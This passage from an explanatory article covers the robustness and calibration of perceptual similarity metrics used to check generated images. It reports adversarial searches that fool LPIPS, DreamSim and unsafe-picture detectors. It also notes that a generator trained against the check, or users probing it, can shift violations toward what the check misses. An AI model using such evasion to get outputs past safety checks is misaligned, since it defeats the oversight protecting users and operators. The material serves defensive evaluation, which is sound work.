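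This helped with both kinds of error. In the search for different-looking pictures with a small LPIPS distance, the results had been about 16 times as far from the original, measured in pixels, as a slightly noisy copy was. E-LPIPS reduced that to 3 times. In the search for nearly invisible changes with a large effect, the altered photo's distance from its original fell from 3.1 to 0.63 times the average distance between two different photos. The protection did not reduce accuracy, since agreement with people on BAPPS was 69.2 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for the ordinary version. However, it takes more computing time. A check with a fixed threshold needs a precise distance, and the researchers recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations to get one. A distance of 0.63 is also large enough to get an altered copy past many stay-away checks.

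In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) doubted this defence because averaging over transformations had failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that an attacker can fool a classifier by changing only its final output, but has to change activations throughout the network to fool LPIPS. Their own searches also took the random transformations into account.

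R-LPIPS instead uses adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the faint change δ that most increases the metric's error, and training then adjusts the metric's weights w to reduce the error on the altered picture:

min_w max_δ loss(w, x + δ), with δ no larger than a set limit

In the R-LPIPS developers' own tests, altering one of the two candidates by up to 8 brightness levels lowered LPIPS's agreement with people from 69.8 to 59.9 percent, averaged over six kinds of distortion. R-LPIPS fell from 69.2 to 62.4 percent. When Croce and colleagues tested R-LPIPS on the same dataset with changes half as large, it scored 7.0 percent. They altered the reference, which affects both distances, and used a stronger search for damaging changes. Some of the difference may also come from how the two teams scored the answers. Still, the reliability of a developer's claim that a metric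 resists attack depends on how strong a search was used to test it.

Croce and colleagues also used adversarial training, but on the whole network instead of LPIPS's weights. They trained a new version of CLIP to give every faintly altered picture nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. The table compares the defences on NIGHTS and on detecting unsafe pictures by their similarity to labelled examples. The searches could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels on NIGHTS and up to 8 on unsafe pictures.

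| Metric | NIGHTS, unaltered (%) | NIGHTS, after search (%) | Unsafe pictures detected, unaltered (%) | Unsafe pictures detected, after search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 95.6 | 5.4 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 35.2 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 65.8 | 26.2 |
| Hardened CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| Hardened CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 78.8 |

Hardening even raised CLIP's agreement with people on unaltered pictures above its original 87.2 percent. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no visible meaning. But tuning on NIGHTS, which captures only one kind of human judgment, made the metric worse at detecting unaltered unsafe pictures, as the last row shows. On BAPPS, where the candidates are much closer to each other, even the best hardened version scored only about 30 percent after a search.

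### What a certificate covers

A test can only show that one search failed, whereas a proof covers every possible search within its limits. LipSim, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, the team behind R-LPIPS, is a network in which no layer can change its output by more than its input has changed. The researchers trained it to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, then tuned it on NIGHTS. Because the embeddings also have length 1, the distance between pictures x and y obeys

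|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the total size of the change, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to every colour value. An exact copy has an even tighter limit, ‖δ‖²/2. To push an exact copy below a cosine of 0.8, which is a distance of 0.2, the change would have to have a size of at least 0.63. On a 224-by-224 picture, that averages about 0.4 of a brightness level per colour value.

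A similar argument covers choices between two candidates. If their distances from the reference are 0.30 and 0.40, and their embeddings are 0.5 apart, no change to the reference smaller than 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 can reverse the choice. The certified score is the share of questions that LipSim answers correctly and would provably still get right after any change of a given size. The margin in the table is a training setting that pushes the two distances further apart.

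| LipSim's training margin | Ordinary score (%) | Certified, size 0.14 (%) | Certified, size 0.28 (%) | Certified, size 0.42 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

These sizes are very small. A change of the first size could shift one colour value by 36 of the 255 levels, or every value by about a tenth of a level. In practice, LipSim held up better than its certificates guarantee. With the smallest margin, it scored 82.9 percent after a search with changes of size 0.5, compared with 46.3 percent for DreamSim. The true worst-case score is between the certified score and the lowest score found by a search so far.

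LipSim is harder to fool by altering pixels, but it makes about four times as many errors as DreamSim on ordinary pictures. It is therefore a poor choice for a company whose users can't alter the pixels of the pictures it checks.

The certificate covers small additions to the pixel values of one picture while the others stay fixed. Cropping a picture, shifting it by a few pixels, or redrawing its subject in the same style usually changes the pixel values far more than that. The certificate also doesn't limit over-invariance. A metric that gave every pair of pictures the same score would satisfy the inequality but be useless. Tramèr and colleagues described this trade-off.

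Another kind of certificate works with existing metrics. The program adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the check on each noisy version, and takes the majority answer. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies this to perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that websites use to recognise known pictures. If the majority answer has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

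can reverse it, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The proof assumes that the registered original stays fixed and the attacker can alter only the picture submitted later. Running the check many times is slow, and the noise can make the metric less accurate. *FS-IQA* (2025) addresses both problems for image-quality metrics by adding the noise to the network's features instead of the pixels, and reports a 30.9 percent better correlation with human scores than earlier certified methods.

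### Setting the threshold from human labels

The scale of a similarity score is arbitrary, so a company has to set its threshold by asking people which outputs break the rule. Those outputs should come from the company's own generator, because scores and kinds of violation differ between generators. The check's reliability depends as much on how common violations are as on how accurate the check is.

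Suppose a generator produces a million outputs, of which 0.1 percent break the rule. The check blocks 95 percent of violations and 2 percent of harmless outputs. It blocks 950 of the 1,000 violations and misses 50. It also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless outputs, so only 4.5 percent of the outputs it blocks are violations.

| Outputs that break the rule (%) | Harmless outputs blocked (%) | Violations caught | False blocks | Blocks that are correct (%) |
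|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 475,000 | 10,000 | 98 |
| 1 | 2 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 950 | 999 | 49 |

The first row resembles a typical test set, in which half the examples are violations. A company could truthfully report that 98 percent of its check's blocks were correct in testing, then find that nearly all the blocks it makes in use are wrong.

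A check can still be useful when few of its blocks are correct. In the main example, it makes about 21 false blocks for each violation it catches. That rate is reasonable if a violation could expose someone to fraud, but far too high if the rule concerns a slight resemblance between two cartoons. The company needs to decide how many false blocks it would accept to prevent one violation before it can choose a threshold.

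Rare violations also mean that people have to label many outputs. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain one violation on average, so finding 100 would take about 100,000 labels. Sampling suspicious outputs more heavily, and correcting for this afterwards, takes fewer labels. If people label one in ten of the outputs that score near or beyond the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, each violation found in the second group counts as 1,000. The estimate of missed violations then depends on a handful of labels, so it can be badly wrong.

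### Conformal risk control

Even with good labels, a threshold that works on the sample may do slightly worse on new outputs. Conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, adds a correction for this. Let λ be the strictness of the check, and let R(λ) be its average loss on n labelled examples, where the loss on one example never exceeds B. To keep the expected loss on a new example at or below α, the method picks the least strict λ for which

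(n / (n + 1)) R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra term treats the unseen example as if it had the worst possible loss.

For a similarity check, the examples can be known violations, with a loss of 1 if the check passes one and 0 if it blocks it. Suppose a company has 100 of them and wants at most a 5 percent chance that a new violation passes. If k of the 100 pass, the formula requires (k + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05, so at most four may pass. With fewer than 19 known violations, no threshold satisfies the formula even if the check blocks them all, and the method falls back on the strictest setting, such as blocking everything.

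The method's guarantee holds even with a poor metric, because a new violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old and new violations by score. But the check may then have to block half of all harmless outputs to satisfy the guarantee.

The 5 percent is an average over possible sets of labels as well as new violations, so a company with an unlucky set of labels can exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on pictures of growths in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10 percent of the affected pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits went over 10 percent. The 5 percent also covers all violations together, so the check could meet it and still miss every violation of one rare kind.

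*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) states that the guarantee applies only when losses are monotone and exchangeable. Monotone means that a stricter check never increases the loss. False passes meet this condition, but the share of blocks that are wrong doesn't, because it can rise or fall as the check gets stricter. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines exchangeable to mean that reordering the old and new examples would not change their joint probability. Roughly, the new violations have to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

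That second condition fails when training the generator to pass the check shifts its violations toward those the check misses. If these grow from 4 to 50 percent of all violations, so does the false-pass rate. Users can have the same effect without training the generator, by learning which requests produce outputs that pass.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for changes to the generator. A developer usually knows how likely the old and new versions are to produce a given output, so it can weight each old label by the new probability divided by the old one. In the example, the missed kind of violation is now 12.5 times as common, so reweighting raises its estimated rate from 4 percent to the correct 50 percent without any new labels.

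Prinster and colleagues limit how much more likely any output may become, and use labels from the old generator to choose the limit. They do this instead of estimating the rate for many candidate generators and picking the most heavily optimised one that looks safe, because that one may look safe only by luck. If no violation could become more than 1.25 times as likely, the missed kind could never exceed 5 percent. The limit is stricter than the KL penalty, which barely rises when a rare flaw becomes ten times as common. The generator stays within the limit by discarding some of its drafts, which takes extra computing time. The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes, so it doesn't cover users who change their requests to get past the check.

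### Human review

Human reviewers can correct errors that no threshold removes, but only in the outputs they see. Outputs that score near the threshold are the obvious ones to send them, because a small error in the score can change the result. Retrained networks may also help to find difficult cases. On questions about broad categories, the uncertainty of the retrained networks in the *Nature* study correlated with how long people took to answer at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with −0.01 to 0.18 before retraining. Slow answers suggest hard questions, so a company could also send reviewers the outputs about which a retrained network is least certain.

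Reviewers would never see some of the worst errors this way. The negated polar bear sentence scored at least 0.93 with every embedding model, so over-invariance would let it easily pass a stay-close check with a threshold of 0.8. Over-sensitivity causes the same problem under a stay-away rule, as when faint noise gave copies of photographs an average DreamSim distance of 0.6. A company that recalibrates its check using only cases near the threshold will also miss these errors, however many labels it collects.

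So reviewers also need a large random sample of confident passes. In the main example, 979,070 outputs pass and 50 of them break the rule. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain no violations. Finding none would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of passes are violations, which could still mean 2,900 of them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of the 50, reviewers would have to check about 58,000 outputs, which would take roughly 490 hours at 30 seconds each. Also reviewing passes on which a different kind of metric disagrees should find more violations per hour, for the same reason that combining dissimilar metrics helped during optimisation. The random sample is still necessary because only it can reveal errors the metrics share.

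Reviewing every block in the example would take about 174 hours and would remove most of the false ones. Suppose reviewers have the same error rates as the check, recognising 95 percent of violations and wrongly confirming 2 percent of harmless blocks, and that their errors are independent of the check's. False blocks would fall from 19,980 to about 400, and the share of correct blocks would rise from 4.5 to 69 percent. The reviewers would also release about 48 real violations, nearly doubling the number that get through.

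These figures assume that each output has a right answer. When people disagree, the company has to decide whose judgment sets the threshold. An illustrator and their readers, for example, would probably set different thresholds for imitation. The 2024 preprint of the *Nature* paper notes that similarity judgments may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, and that human judgment has flaws that may be better left out of a technical system.

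The way the company combines the answers matters as much as whom it asks. If a cloned voice fools one listener in five, a majority vote of five reviewers will block it about 6 percent of the time. Blocking it whenever at least one of the five is fooled raises that to 67 percent, but also blocks many more harmless recordings. For a rule against deception, it makes more sense to limit the share of listeners who may be fooled, and to label each recording with the share of listeners it fools instead of a yes or no. Estimating that share takes many listeners per recording. With 100 listeners and a true share of 20 percent, the margin of error is still about 8 percentage points, and at 30 seconds each, one recording takes 50 minutes of listening.
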